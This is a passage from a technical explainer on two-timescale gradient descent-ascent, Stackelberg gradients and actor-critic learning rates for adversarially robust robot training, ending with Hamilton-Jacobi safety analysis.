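Jin and colleagues then studied the limit as $\tau$ goes to infinity. The eigenvalues of $J_\tau$ split into two groups: one for each of the agent's parameters, which approach the eigenvalues of $S$, and one for each of the adversary's parameters, which grow like $\tau$ times the eigenvalues of $-B$. In the table, the eigenvalues at $\tau=1000$ are 7.06 and 991, close to $S=7$ and $-\tau B=1000$. Both groups have positive real parts if $S\succ0$ and $B\prec0$, the conditions that define a strict local minimax point. In the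 limit, the stable points are therefore exactly the strict local minimax points, except perhaps for some points where $B$ is singular.

Intuitively, a very fast adversary finds its new best reply before the agent has moved appreciably, so the agent is in effect descending its worst-case cost. According to Fiez and Ratliff, a 1986 control theory book already contained an equivalent result for systems with a fast part and a slow part.

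Training requires a finite ratio $\tau$, and Jin and colleagues proved that no finite ratio is large enough for all games. For two single-parameter players with $A$ and $B$ both negative and $S$ positive, the threshold for stability is $A/B$, which can be arbitrarily large. For example, the origin of $-50x^2+11xy-\tfrac12y^2$ is a strict local minimax point, but it is stable only for $\tau$ above 100.

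### A finite threshold for each point

Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite ratio is enough for each point. Suppose that $B$ and $S$ are both invertible at a critical point. Then the point is stable for every $\tau$ above some finite $\tau^*$ if and only if it is a strict local minimax point (Theorem 3). A spurious point, which is stable at equal rates but isn't a strict local minimax point, is unstable for every $\tau$ above some finite $\tau_0$ (Theorem 4).

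If a game has finitely many critical points and all of them meet the condition, a ratio above the largest threshold makes the strict local minimax points the only critical points that attract training. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that this doesn't rule out cycles.

Their proof of Theorem 3 uses a *guard map*, a function $\nu(\tau)$ that is zero when the system is at the boundary of stability. The eigenvalues of $J_\tau$ change continuously with $\tau$, so a stable point can become unstable only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. When each of the two players has a single parameter, the trace of $J_\tau$ times its determinant is a guard map. In the first game this product is $7\tau(\tau-2)$, and its largest root, 2, is the threshold.

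For larger games, Fiez and Ratliff replace the trace with the determinant of a bigger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums $\lambda_i+\lambda_j$ of pairs of eigenvalues of $-J_\tau$. When a complex pair reaches the imaginary axis at $\pm ib$, its sum is zero, so the determinant is also zero. By the earlier result, a strict local minimax point is stable when $\tau$ is very large. It stays stable as $\tau$ falls until $\nu$ first reaches zero, at its largest root $\tau^*$.

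The threshold $\tau^*$ is the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix with $n_1n_2$ rows, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the players' parameter counts. If the matrix has no such eigenvalue, the point is stable at every ratio. This threshold is exact. In another four-parameter example, the formula gave 2, and simulated training circled the equilibrium at $\tau=2$ but converged at 2.5, 3, 5 and 10. In contrast, $\tau_0$ in Theorem 4 is only an upper estimate, and a spurious point may become unstable well below it.

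### How fast, and with how much noise

Near a stable point, the error shrinks geometrically if the step is below the limit. The long-run factor per update is the largest value of $|1-\eta\lambda|$ over all the eigenvalues. Fiez and Ratliff give a formula for the rate, but it uses only the eigenvalue that sets the step limit, so it can overstate how fast the error shrinks. In the first game with $\tau=100$ and $\eta=0.001$, the formula gives a factor of about 0.978 per update. The true factor is 0.992 because of the eigenvalue 7.76, so reducing the error by a given amount takes nearly three times as many updates as the formula predicts.

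Like the guarantee, the rate is local. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) rules out an efficient general method that works from any starting point, because finding even an approximately stationary point can take exponentially many queries when objective functions are as irregular as those of neural networks can be.

Fiez and Ratliff extend their result to noisy gradients, such as those estimated from a batch of walks, if three conditions hold:

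- The noise averages to zero at every update.
- Its variance is finite and doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the parameters.
- The step sizes $\eta_k$ shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence $1/k$ qualifies.

Training then converges locally to the strict local minimax point with probability one. The theorem as printed allows every ratio, but its proof assumes $\tau>\tau^*$, and the first game at $\tau=1$ shows why this assumption is needed. An unlucky batch can still move the parameters out of the neighbourhood, so the guarantee is best read as applying only to runs that stay inside it.

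The new result keeps the ratio of the step sizes fixed as both shrink, whereas earlier proofs needed the ratio to grow without limit. Fiez and Ratliff say that a growing ratio makes training stall in practice. They add that steps like $1/k$ also often shrink too quickly, and point to slower schedules with similar guarantees.

The condition that gradient errors average to zero is probably the hardest one to meet with deep networks. A critic that consistently underestimates the return, as Wu and colleagues observed under attack, can bias the gradients, and more data of the same kind won't remove that bias.

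### Why nobody can look up the threshold

Theorem 3 is hard to apply in practice because its threshold depends on $A$, $B$ and $C$ at the equilibrium, which training is supposed to find.

Even when the equilibrium is known, the calculation for two small policy networks with 10,000 weights each involves a matrix with 100 million rows. Storing it in full at eight bytes per entry would take 80 petabytes. Checking one chosen ratio at the end of a run is far more practical, because $J_\tau$ has only 20,000 rows and fits in about 3 gigabytes. But its entries are second derivatives of an expected cost, and estimating them from simulated walks adds noise.

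A ratio that worked for one network may not work for another either, because the threshold depends on the units of the parameters. In the first game, if we write the push as $y=u/10$ and the adversary learns $u$ instead of $y$, every push is still available at the same penalty. But $B$ is now $-0.01$, and the threshold has risen from 2 to 200. Adam and other common deep learning optimisers also scale the step for each weight separately, so the two learning rates in a configuration file don't determine $\tau$ as the theorem defines it.

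In practice, the ratio is a setting to tune. Fiez and Ratliff tuned it for *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network (the generator) makes fake data and a second (the discriminator) learns to tell it from real data. On two standard image datasets, they found that a well-chosen ratio improved both stability and results, and that the best choice depended on how strongly they regularised the discriminator. The theorems explain why tuning the ratio can help and why a ratio of 1 is a poor default.

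### ReLU networks have no strict equilibria

Applying these theorems to neural networks raises a more basic problem. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. So if we multiply all the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer by a positive factor and divide the weights that leave it by the same factor, the network computes the same policy. Each network therefore lies on a curve of networks that behave identically, and the objective is constant along the curve.

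Suppose that the adversary's network has such a layer, and let $v$ be the direction of the curve at a critical point. Changing the scale doesn't turn a critical point into a noncritical one, so both players' gradients stay at zero along the curve. Differentiating them in the direction $v$ gives

$$Bv=0,\qquad Cv=0.$$

So $B$ is singular, and the point can't be a strict local minimax point. If the agent's network has the symmetry instead, the same argument gives a direction $u$ with $Au=0$ and $C^{\top}u=0$. Then either $B$ is singular or $Su=0$, and the point again isn't strict. (The argument fails only if all the weights that enter and leave the layer are zero, because rescaling then changes nothing.)

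Therefore, if either player is a ReLU network, Theorems 3 and 4 don't apply to essentially any critical point. Games between ReLU networks are exceptions, even though strict equilibria may be typical among all smooth games. Networks with tanh units don't have this scaling symmetry, though they may have flat directions for other reasons.

How much does this matter? Take a tiny adversary whose push is $y=ab$, where $a>0$ is the weight into a ReLU unit and $b$ is the weight out of it. Let the cost be that of the first game with the equilibrium push moved from 0 to 1:

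$$f=-x^2+3x(ab-1)-\tfrac12(ab-1)^2.$$

Every pair with $ab=1$ is now an equilibrium with $x=0$. The Jacobian always has one zero eigenvalue, and the other two have positive real parts when $\tau>2/(a^2+b^2)$. Training that starts near such a pair converges to a point on the curve $ab=1$. All pairs on the curve produce the same push, so the zero eigenvalue is harmless in this game. Standard results on dynamical systems cover such curves of equilibria, but Fiez and Ratliff's Theorem 3 doesn't.

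The scaling still affects training. At $a=b=1$ the threshold is 1, but at $a=10$, $b=0.1$ it is about 0.02. The adversary's largest safe step falls in roughly the same proportion. The two networks push the robot identically, so an engineer could not tell from their behaviour which one had been trained.

*Weight decay*, a small penalty on the size of the weights, breaks the symmetry because networks on the curve differ in size. Subtracting $\tfrac12\mu(a^2+b^2)$ from the adversary's objective leaves only a balanced pair, with $a=b$, as an equilibrium. This equilibrium is barely strict, because the curvature along the old curve is only $-2\mu$. With $\mu=0.001$, $\tau=4$ and an agent step of 0.05, it takes about 17,000 updates to cut an error in that direction by a factor of 1000. The theorem now applies, but the resulting convergence rate is set by a direction that barely affects the push.

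In their analysis of generative adversarial networks, Fiez and Ratliff instead assume that equivalent weights form smooth surfaces, and they require curvature only in directions that leave those surfaces. With a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, they prove local convergence at every ratio. Something similar might work for robot training, but the proof also assumes that the generator reproduces the real data exactly at equilibrium, which makes $A$ zero and greatly simplifies the Jacobian. That assumption has no obvious counterpart for a robot that is being pushed.

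### Looking ahead one step

The flat directions of a ReLU network don't affect the opponent's gradient. Degeneracy is more harmful when flat directions do affect it. In the game $xy$, for example, $B$ is zero but $C$ isn't, and the iterates rotate endlessly. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) proved in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* that τ-GDA with a large ratio fails to converge to a whole class of degenerate local minimax points from almost every starting point.

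Their remedy is the *extragradient* method. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, return to where they were, and use the new gradients for the real step. Write $g=(\nabla_\theta f,-\nabla_\psi f)$ and let $\Lambda_\tau$ multiply the adversary's part by $\tau$. The update is then

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\Lambda_\tau\,g\bigl(z_k-\eta\Lambda_\tau\,g(z_k)\bigr).$$

In the game $xy$ with $\tau=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, each extragradient update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4=0.9901$. After 100 updates, the distance is 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times under GDA. Each extragradient update needs a second gradient evaluation, which for a robot policy usually means simulating a second batch of walks.

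Optimistic GDA, which Daskalakis and Panageas analysed, adds similar damping by reusing the previous gradient, so it needs only one new gradient evaluation per step. But this damping can also stabilise undesirable points. They show that, with equal learning rates, optimistic GDA is stable at the origin of $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+4xy$, even though $y=0$ minimises the function the adversary is trying to maximise there. Plain GDA spirals away from the origin.

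Chae and colleagues adapt the Schur complement to separate good degenerate points from bad ones. As in Zhang and colleagues' test, a move by the agent needs no curvature check if the adversary can respond along a flat direction and harm the agent in proportion to the size of the move. The *restricted* Schur complement therefore covers only the agent's other directions.

The main theorem requires $J_\tau$ to be invertible, along with either $B$ or the restricted Schur complement. Under these assumptions, a point is stable under the two-timescale extragradient method at all large enough timescale ratios if the restricted Schur complement has no negative eigenvalues and $B$ has no positive ones. The step size must be below an upper limit and sometimes also above a lower limit, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to check. A second theorem shows that, from almost every starting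 point, the method avoids points that fail these eigenvalue conditions, again at large ratios.

These theorems cover $xy$ but not ReLU networks. The direction $v$ satisfies $Bv=0$ and $Cv=0$, so $J_\tau$ is singular and the stability theorem doesn't apply. If both players use ReLU networks, $B$ and the restricted Schur complement are both singular, so the avoidance theorem doesn't apply either. The method may still work in such cases. Chae and colleagues give a five-parameter quadratic game whose local minimax points form a straight line, so $J_\tau$ is singular at all of them. Extragradient converges to points on the line, and τ-GDA almost never does. But the proof relies on a special property of that game, which a walking robot's cost function may not have.

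## Which player should lead, and how is leadership built into the updates?

If the adversary learns fast enough, gradient descent-ascent tends toward points where the agent leads and the adversary follows. The ratio of their learning rates therefore affects which game the players solve as well as whether they converge. Other training rules can also make the agent the leader, and some work even when both players learn at the same rate.

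### Committing, updating and learning speed

In adversarial training, "going first" can mean committing first in the game, updating first in the code, or learning faster, and none of these implies another.

The problem is $\min_\theta\max_\psi f$ if the agent commits first and $\max_\psi\min_\theta f$ if the adversary does. The two problems can have very different values, as in the $\sin(x+y)$ example.

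Which player updates first in the code hardly matters. When the agent and adversary alternate single updates, starting with the adversary only adds one adversary update at the beginning. Published algorithms use both orders. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a value network as the leader and a feature network as the follower, and updates the follower first in each round. The safety method of Wang and colleagues updates the leader first.

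The leader must learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower can stay close to its best reply. The agent leads when $\tau$ is large, and the adversary leads when $\tau$ is close to zero.

### Why the agent commits first

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues apply Jin and colleagues' argument about the order of play to robots. An engineer chooses a policy before the robot walks on the floor where it will be used, so Huang and colleagues make the agent the leader and criticise most earlier methods for aiming at a Nash equilibrium.

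Wang and colleagues make the same choice for safety analysis, where the aim is to find the safety margin the agent can keep under the worst disturbance. In their equation for this margin, the disturbance can respond to the agent's action within each time step. This assumption is cautious because a policy that is safe against such an adversary is also safe against one that knows less.

They add that an equilibrium between whole policies generally differs from one in which the players take turns at every time step. Their learned adversary receives only the state, not the torque that the agent is applying. This needn't weaken it against a deterministic policy, since each state then leads to only one torque, which the adversary can learn to anticipate. An adversary that saw each torque before pushing could do more damage against a randomised policy.

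The game $f=-x^2+3xy-\tfrac12y^2$ loses its equilibrium if the adversary leads instead of the agent. When the agent commits first to a lean $x$, the adversary's best reply is $y=3x$, which gives $f=3.5x^2$, so the agent, which minimizes $f$, stays upright at $x=0$. When the adversary commits first, the agent has no best reply, because $f$ curves downward in $x$ and a large enough lean can lower it without limit.

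Limiting the lean to between −1 and 1 restores a solution, but a poor one. The agent responds to any push by leaning fully against it, which gives a cost of $-1-3|y|-\tfrac12y^2$. The adversary therefore does best by not pushing, and the agent leans fully to one side at a cost of −1. This is lower than the cost of 0 for standing upright, but if we freeze the agent at $x=1$ and train a new adversary, the adversary will push with $y=3$ and raise the cost to 3.5.

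### Four ways to include the adversary's reply

An engineer who wants the agent to lead can do one of the following:

- Give the adversary a higher learning rate.
- Let the adversary take several steps for each agent step.
- Correct the agent's gradient for the reply that the adversary is likely to make. The corrected gradient is the *Stackelberg gradient*.
- Retrain the adversary to a best response before every agent update.

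The table shows these applied to the game above, with an agent step of 0.1. The last column is the factor by which each agent update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium in the long run.

| Training rule | Work per agent update | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal learning rates | one gradient per player | 1.08 |
| Adversary's rate ten times higher | one gradient per player | 0.95 |
| Ten adversary steps per agent step | one agent gradient, ten adversary gradients | 0.65 |
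| Stackelberg gradient, equal rates | one gradient per player and a second-derivative correction | 0.90 |
| Fully retrained adversary | one agent gradient and a complete training run | 0.30 |

Ten small adversary steps do better here than one step ten times as long. With the long step, the two players update simultaneously, so the adversary moves exactly to its best reply to the agent's previous lean. The small steps come after the agent's update and respond to its new lean.

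Full retraining converges fastest per agent update but takes by far the most computation. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) uses it in a harder setting, where the leader doesn't know the follower's reward. In each round, the follower learns a best response from scratch, and the leader infers a reward from the follower's behaviour and uses it to compute a gradient. A retrained neural adversary may also find a different attack each time, which makes the agent's gradient jump from one round to the next.

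### Deriving the Stackelberg gradient

Suppose that the leader minimises $f(\theta,\psi)$ and the follower maximises its own objective $g(\theta,\psi)$. In a zero-sum game, $g=f$. Let $r(\theta)$ be the follower's best response. The follower's gradient is zero there:

$$\nabla_\psi g(\theta,r(\theta))=0.$$

By the *implicit function theorem*, if the follower's Hessian $\nabla^2_\psi g$ is invertible at such a point, this equation defines a single smooth response $r$ for all nearby $\theta$. The left side stays at zero as $\theta$ changes, so its derivative is also zero:

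$$\nabla_{\psi\theta}g+\nabla^2_\psi g\;r'(\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r'(\theta)=-(\nabla^2_\psi g)^{-1}\nabla_{\psi\theta}g.$$

The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative, which is the Stackelberg gradient:

$$Df=\nabla_\theta f+r'(\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\psi f=\nabla_\theta f-\nabla_{\theta\psi}g\,(\nabla^2_\psi g)^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi f.$$

In training, the leader evaluates this formula at the follower's current parameters, although it is strictly correct only at the best response.

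For the game above, $r'(x)=3$, and the Stackelberg gradient is

$$(-2x+3y)+3\,(3x-y)=7x.$$

The push has cancelled out of the lean's update, so with a step of 0.1 each update multiplies the lean by 0.3 whatever the adversary does. The push then decays toward zero too. Starting from $(1,0)$ with equal learning rates, it is about 0.00001 after 100 updates. Over the same 100 updates, plain gradient descent-ascent would multiply the distance from equilibrium by roughly 2,600.

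The same cancellation happens near any critical point of a zero-sum game where $B$ is invertible. If we measure $\theta$ and $\psi$ from that point, the ordinary gradient is approximately $A\theta+C\psi$ and the Stackelberg gradient is approximately $S\theta$. The Jacobian of the updates becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}S&0\\-\tau C^{\top}&-\tau B\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are those of $S$ and $-\tau B$. At a strict local minimax point all of them are positive, so the point is stable at every ratio $\tau$ and there is no threshold to find.

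### When the correction matters

The extra term in $Df$ contains the factor $\nabla_\psi f$, which is zero at the follower's best response in a zero-sum game. The term therefore helps only before the adversary reaches its best response. Once the adversary does, the term vanishes and the ordinary gradient is correct, which is why the retrained adversary in the table needed no correction.

In a *general-sum* game, where one player's loss need not be the other's gain, the follower's best response makes $\nabla_\psi g$ zero but not $\nabla_\psi f$, so the extra term matters even at the best response. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a three-state example in which the leader earns a reward only if the follower takes the longer of two loops. The leader has to keep that loop attractive to the follower, but an ordinary gradient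 leaves out the leader's influence on the follower's choice.

The formula also needs an invertible follower Hessian, a condition that essentially always fails at the critical points of a ReLU adversary. Huang and colleagues therefore replace $\nabla^2_\psi g$ with $\nabla^2_\psi g-\lambda I$. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the ordinary gradient. The added term can also help convergence. In the game $xy$, where the follower's Hessian is zero, $\lambda=1$ changes the agent's gradient from $y$ to $y+x$, and the added $x$ damps the endless rotation.

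### An actor that leads its critic

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) applies the Stackelberg gradient to ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no adversary. The players are the actor and the critic. The game is general-sum because the actor is trained to lower the estimated cost and the critic is trained to make that estimate accurate.

In costs, let $J(\theta,w)$ be the critic's estimate of the actor's cost and $L(\theta,w)$ the critic's squared error, where $w$ are the critic's weights. If the actor leads, it descends

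$$DJ=\nabla_\theta J-\nabla_{\theta w}L\,(\nabla^2_wL)^{-1}\nabla_wJ,$$

while the critic takes ordinary gradient steps on $L$. If the critic leads, it descends

$$DL=\nabla_wL-\nabla_{w\theta}J\,(\nabla^2_\theta J)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L,$$

and the actor takes ordinary steps on $J$.

Zheng and colleagues modified three existing algorithms in this way. In the basic actor-critic algorithm, the critic evaluates the current policy, so they made it the follower. The other two, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), learn from stored data that may come from older policies. Which player should lead is less obvious there, and the researchers tried both orders.

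Their example is a one-step task with reward $-\tfrac15\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the action itself, so the cost is $\tfrac15\theta^2$ and the best action is 0. The critic can represent only a straight line, $w\theta$, which it fits to the true cost of the current action by minimising $(w\theta-\tfrac15\theta^2)^2$. Its best response is $w=\theta/5$.

An actor that follows the ordinary gradient treats $w$ as fixed. Even when the critic has fully responded, this actor computes a slope of $\theta/5$, half the true cost's slope of $2\theta/5$. The Stackelberg gradient includes the other half. In Zheng and colleagues' plots, ordinary training cycles widely before reaching the solution, while the Stackelberg version reaches it without cycling. When they added a bonus for random actions, as SAC does, the two methods behaved alike.

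This example also shows a problem with making the critic the leader. The actor's objective $w\theta$ is linear in $\theta$, so $\nabla^2_\theta J$ is zero, and the critic-led gradient doesn't exist unless a constant is added to $\nabla^2_\theta J$. A critic's squared error is more likely to have the curvature that an actor-led gradient needs.

The convergence theorem assumes a differential Stackelberg equilibrium that is stable when both players follow these gradients in continuous time. Training that starts close enough converges to that equilibrium with probability one, under conditions on noise and step sizes much like those for τ-GDA. The leader's learning rate must also become negligible compared with the follower's.

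The one-step example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because the critic's curvature, $2\theta^2$, is zero at the solution, which therefore isn't a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The experiments also depart from the theory. The Stackelberg gradient multiplies several averages together, and Zheng and colleagues describe their method of estimating it as a heuristic. Their DDPG and SAC networks also use ReLU units and the Adam optimiser.

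They tested the algorithms on simulated control tasks and plotted the return during training:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic actor-critic, actor leads | best on every task when the critic took several steps per actor step |
| DDPG, actor leads | clearly better than DDPG on every task |
| DDPG, critic leads | better overall, except on the two-legged walker |
| SAC, actor leads | better than SAC or comparable, with a smaller gain |

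On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the Stackelberg version with one critic step per actor step did better than the ordinary version with 80 critic steps per actor step. The correction helped more than the extra critic training, at least on an easy task. Actor-led versions beat critic-led ones throughout.

Each leader update took about as much computation as 15 ordinary gradients, because Zheng and colleagues solved the linear system in ten iterations instead of inverting the Hessian. Training took only about twice as long overall, since most of the time goes into simulation.

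The basic algorithm uses $\lambda=0$ on CartPole but $\lambda=500$ on the continuous control tasks. A constant this large shrinks the correction by an amount that depends on the critic's curvature. In the lean-and-push game, where the follower's curvature is 1, the plain method needs a ratio above 2 and the exact Stackelberg gradient works at any ratio, but with $\lambda=500$ the ratio must exceed 1.98. If the critics' curvature was similarly mild on the continuous control tasks, the actor was following nearly its ordinary gradient.

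### An agent that leads its adversary

Huang and colleagues use the Stackelberg gradient for the agent in adversarial training. They also soften the adversary, because a purely hostile one may make the task impossible. In costs, it maximises

$$g(\theta,\psi)=\alpha f(\theta,\psi)-(1-\alpha)\,m(\psi),$$

where $m(\psi)$ is the lowest cost that any policy could achieve against $\psi$. With $\alpha=1$ this is the usual worst case. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the adversary maximises the agent's *regret*, the gap between its cost and the lowest possible one. With $\alpha=0$ it makes the task as easy as it can. A third policy, the *oracle*, trains against the current adversary to estimate $m(\psi)$.

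The game is no longer zero-sum when $\alpha<1$. At the adversary's best response, $\alpha\nabla_\psi f$ equals $(1-\alpha)\nabla m$, which usually isn't zero. The Stackelberg correction therefore remains useful even against a fully trained adversary.

In the first experiment, a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled the aggressiveness of another car. The baseline was a zero-sum game in which the adversary took three steps for each agent step. After about 20 iterations, the baseline adversary had learned to block the lane, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and the Stackelberg gradient, the agent learned to move into the middle lane and then immediately into the far one. It also did much better across the aggressiveness levels used for testing.

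The two methods differ in the adversary's objective as well as in the agent's gradient, so this result shouldn't be credited to the order of play. The baseline failed because its adversary could make the task unsolvable, and a better gradient wouldn't have changed that.

The second experiment separates the two changes. The agent lands a spacecraft while the adversary delays its commands by up to ten steps. Huang and colleagues fixed $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and compared equal updates, three adversary steps per agent step, and the Stackelberg gradient. The Stackelberg gradient gave steadier training and less variation between runs, though they used only five random seeds per method. Agents trained with $\alpha$ set to 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays, those trained with 0 weren't robust, and those trained with 0.6 or 1 were too cautious.

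Huang and colleagues say that the Stackelberg updates have known convergence guarantees, but they cite a general theorem from 2020 and don't prove that their own algorithm satisfies its conditions. There are three reasons to doubt that it does. The theorem covers two players, and the oracle is a third learner. The agent's update inverts a noisy estimate of the Hessian, which generally gives a biased gradient even if the estimate is unbiased. Finally, all the policies share one learning rate, whereas the version of the theorem for noisy updates, as Zheng and colleagues use it, requires the leader's learning rate to keep shrinking relative to the follower's.

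Their definition of a differential Stackelberg equilibrium also does not require the adversary's reply to be a maximum. Under this definition, the origin would count as an equilibrium of $x^2+\tfrac12y^2$, even though $y=0$ is the adversary's least damaging push. This is probably an oversight, but a proof would need the missing condition.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) reports similar benefits when several agents learn together. The method's first version trained the policies against an attack in the usual way and was often unstable. Making the policies the leader gave steadier training and better results under light disturbances.

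### Avoiding second derivatives

Computing and inverting the follower's Hessian takes a lot of computation for a large network, and Huang and colleagues left efficient methods to future work. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* that solving the linear system can also be numerically unstable. They use the Nyström method, which approximates a large matrix from a sample of its columns, and train the critic towards a best response before each actor update. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm converges in polynomial time to a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a local equilibrium. The proof assumes a linear parametrisation of the critic's objective, which a deep critic doesn't have.

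A different approach is to measure the effect of the follower's reply instead of calculating it. Maheshwari, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent First-Order Methods for Bi-level Optimization and Stackelberg Games*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a random direction $v$ of length 1 and shift the leader's weights slightly, from $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta v$.
2. Keep two copies of the follower. Train one against $\theta$ and the other against $\theta+\delta v$, for $K$ gradient steps each.
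3. Compare the leader's costs against the two followers and move the leader against the estimated gradient

$$\frac{d}{\delta}\Bigl(f(\theta+\delta v,\hat\psi)-f(\theta,\psi)\Bigr)v,$$

where $d$ is the number of leader weights and $\hat\psi$ is the follower trained against the shifted leader.

In the lean-and-push game with $x=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two costs are 0.035 and 0.04235 if both followers respond fully. This gives an estimated slope of 0.735, close to the true slope of 0.7. But an error of only 0.001 in either cost would change the estimate by 0.1, and costs from simulated walks contain errors.

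Maheshwari and colleagues bound the smallest expected squared gradient over $T$ leader updates. Apart from logarithmic factors and an error from the follower's incomplete training, the bound is proportional to $d/\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of leader parameters. For a leader with 10,000 weights and a target of 0.1, that is about ten billion leader updates, ignoring constants. The bound may be pessimistic, but the method looks better suited to a leader with a few parameters than to a neural policy.

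The result doesn't require training to start near an equilibrium, but it assumes that the follower has exactly one best response to every possible leader, and that the follower's training approaches that response at a known rate from any start. An adversary with two equally good attacks violates the first assumption, and so does a ReLU adversary, because many sets of weights give the same policy.

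Maheshwari and colleagues say that a larger $K$ removes the error from incomplete training, but in the theorem as printed, the follower's step size shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. A hundred steps at a hundredth of the length bring the follower about as close to its best response as one full step, so it is hard to see how raising $K$ alone could remove the error.

The method in *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (Li and Han, 2023) needs even less information. The leader observes only an approximately optimal reply, not the follower's objective. It converges geometrically to a neighbourhood of the best solution if its cost, with the follower's reply included, is smooth and shaped like a single bowl. The leader's cost in the lean-and-push game has this shape, but a walking robot's cost almost certainly doesn't. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg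 Equilibrium* (2025) proposes a first-order method for games with several followers.

### How fast should the critic learn?

Adversarial training with a critic has three learners, and researchers disagree about which should be the slowest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard view that convergence requires the critic to learn faster than the actor, so that the actor always has nearly correct estimates for its current policy. This view comes from training without an adversary. The critic's features must also be rich enough that its remaining errors don't bias the actor's gradient. The actor leads in this arrangement, as it does in the version that worked best for Zheng and colleagues.

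Convergence does not always require the critic to learn faster than the actor, however. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the actor the faster learner and proves convergence for small problems in which the learners store a separate entry for every state. Training with a fast critic resembles classical *policy iteration*, which evaluates a policy fully and then improves it, while training with a slow critic resembles classical *value iteration*, which finds the best actions for the current estimates and then updates the estimates. In experiments, actor-critic and critic-actor performed about equally well. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extends critic-actor to approximate critics, again with a proof, and reports about half the training time on two of three tasks.

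Still, an approximate critic can make the slow version fail. In the earlier one-step task with cost $\tfrac15\theta^2$, now with actions from −1 to 1, a very slow critic gives the actor time to finish minimising $w\theta$. When $w$ is positive, the actor goes to $\theta=-1$, where the true cost is 0.2, and the critic lowers $w$. Once $w$ is negative, the actor goes to $\theta=1$, and the critic raises $w$ again. The actor keeps jumping between the two worst actions. A fast critic would keep $w$ near $\theta/5$, and the actor would move steadily to 0.

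Part of the problem is that the critic can't represent a cost that is high at both ends. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2011) argues more generally that an actor trained to completion between critic updates behaves much like value iteration, so examples in which value iteration diverges apply to it too. This doesn't contradict the 2024 proof, which covers one algorithm under its own assumptions.

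In Wang and colleagues' adversarial method, a slow critic leads both actors, and their theorem requires the critic's learning rate to become negligible compared with the actors' rates. This resembles value iteration for a game, which solves the game between agent and adversary for the current estimates and then updates the estimates. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the critic-led versions always did worse than the actor-led ones, but none of those experiments included an adversary.

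Each choice has a drawback when there are two actors. A fast critic has to track both of them at once, which takes many simulated walks. If the critic is slow, the actors may settle into an equilibrium of the game defined by its current estimates. A robot trained this way could be well prepared for pushes whose damage the critic overestimates and badly prepared for those it underestimates.

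## Why do neural safety methods usually lack convergence guarantees?

Neural methods for robot safety often train an agent, an adversary and a critic together. The critic estimates how close the robot will come to disaster, rather than its total cost. This calculation provably converges when a table replaces the three networks, but the proof doesn't hold for the networks themselves. Wang and colleagues say that most neural safety methods with more than one player have no convergence guarantee.

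### The states a robot can defend

An engineer specifies the *failure set*, the states that the robot must never enter, such as those in which a car overlaps an obstacle. The *safe set* contains every state from which some policy can keep the robot out of the failure set forever, despite any disturbance within set limits. A car one metre from a wall and moving too fast to stop is outside the safe set, even though it hasn't failed yet.

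*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* turns this yes-or-no question into a number. Let $\ell(s)$ be a danger score that is positive exactly in the failure set. For example, it could be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, turning positive when the car overlaps one. (Most safety papers flip the sign and have the agent maximise a safety margin.) The cost of a run is the highest danger score the robot ever reaches, so it is a maximum over time instead of a sum. The *value* $V(s)$ is this peak when both players play as well as possible from state $s$. It satisfies the *Isaacs equation*, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

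$$V(s)=\max\Bigl\{\ell(s),\;\min_{a}\max_{w}V(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$ and disturbance $w$. In words, the worst danger from now on is either the present danger or the worst danger from the next state, whichever is larger. The agent chooses its action first and the disturbance then chooses the most harmful reply. The safe set consists of the states where $V(s)\le 0$.

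The standard way to solve this equation is to store $V$ on a grid of states and update it until it stops changing, but the storage required limits grid solvers to five or six state variables. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) used a grid for a simulated car with five state variables. The grid had about 91 million values, or about 39 grid points per variable, and took up 0.7 gigabytes. At that resolution, a sixth variable would raise the storage to 27 gigabytes and a seventh to about a terabyte. The four-legged robot that Wang and colleagues use has 36 state variables and would need about $10^{57}$ values.

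### A discount that makes the table converge

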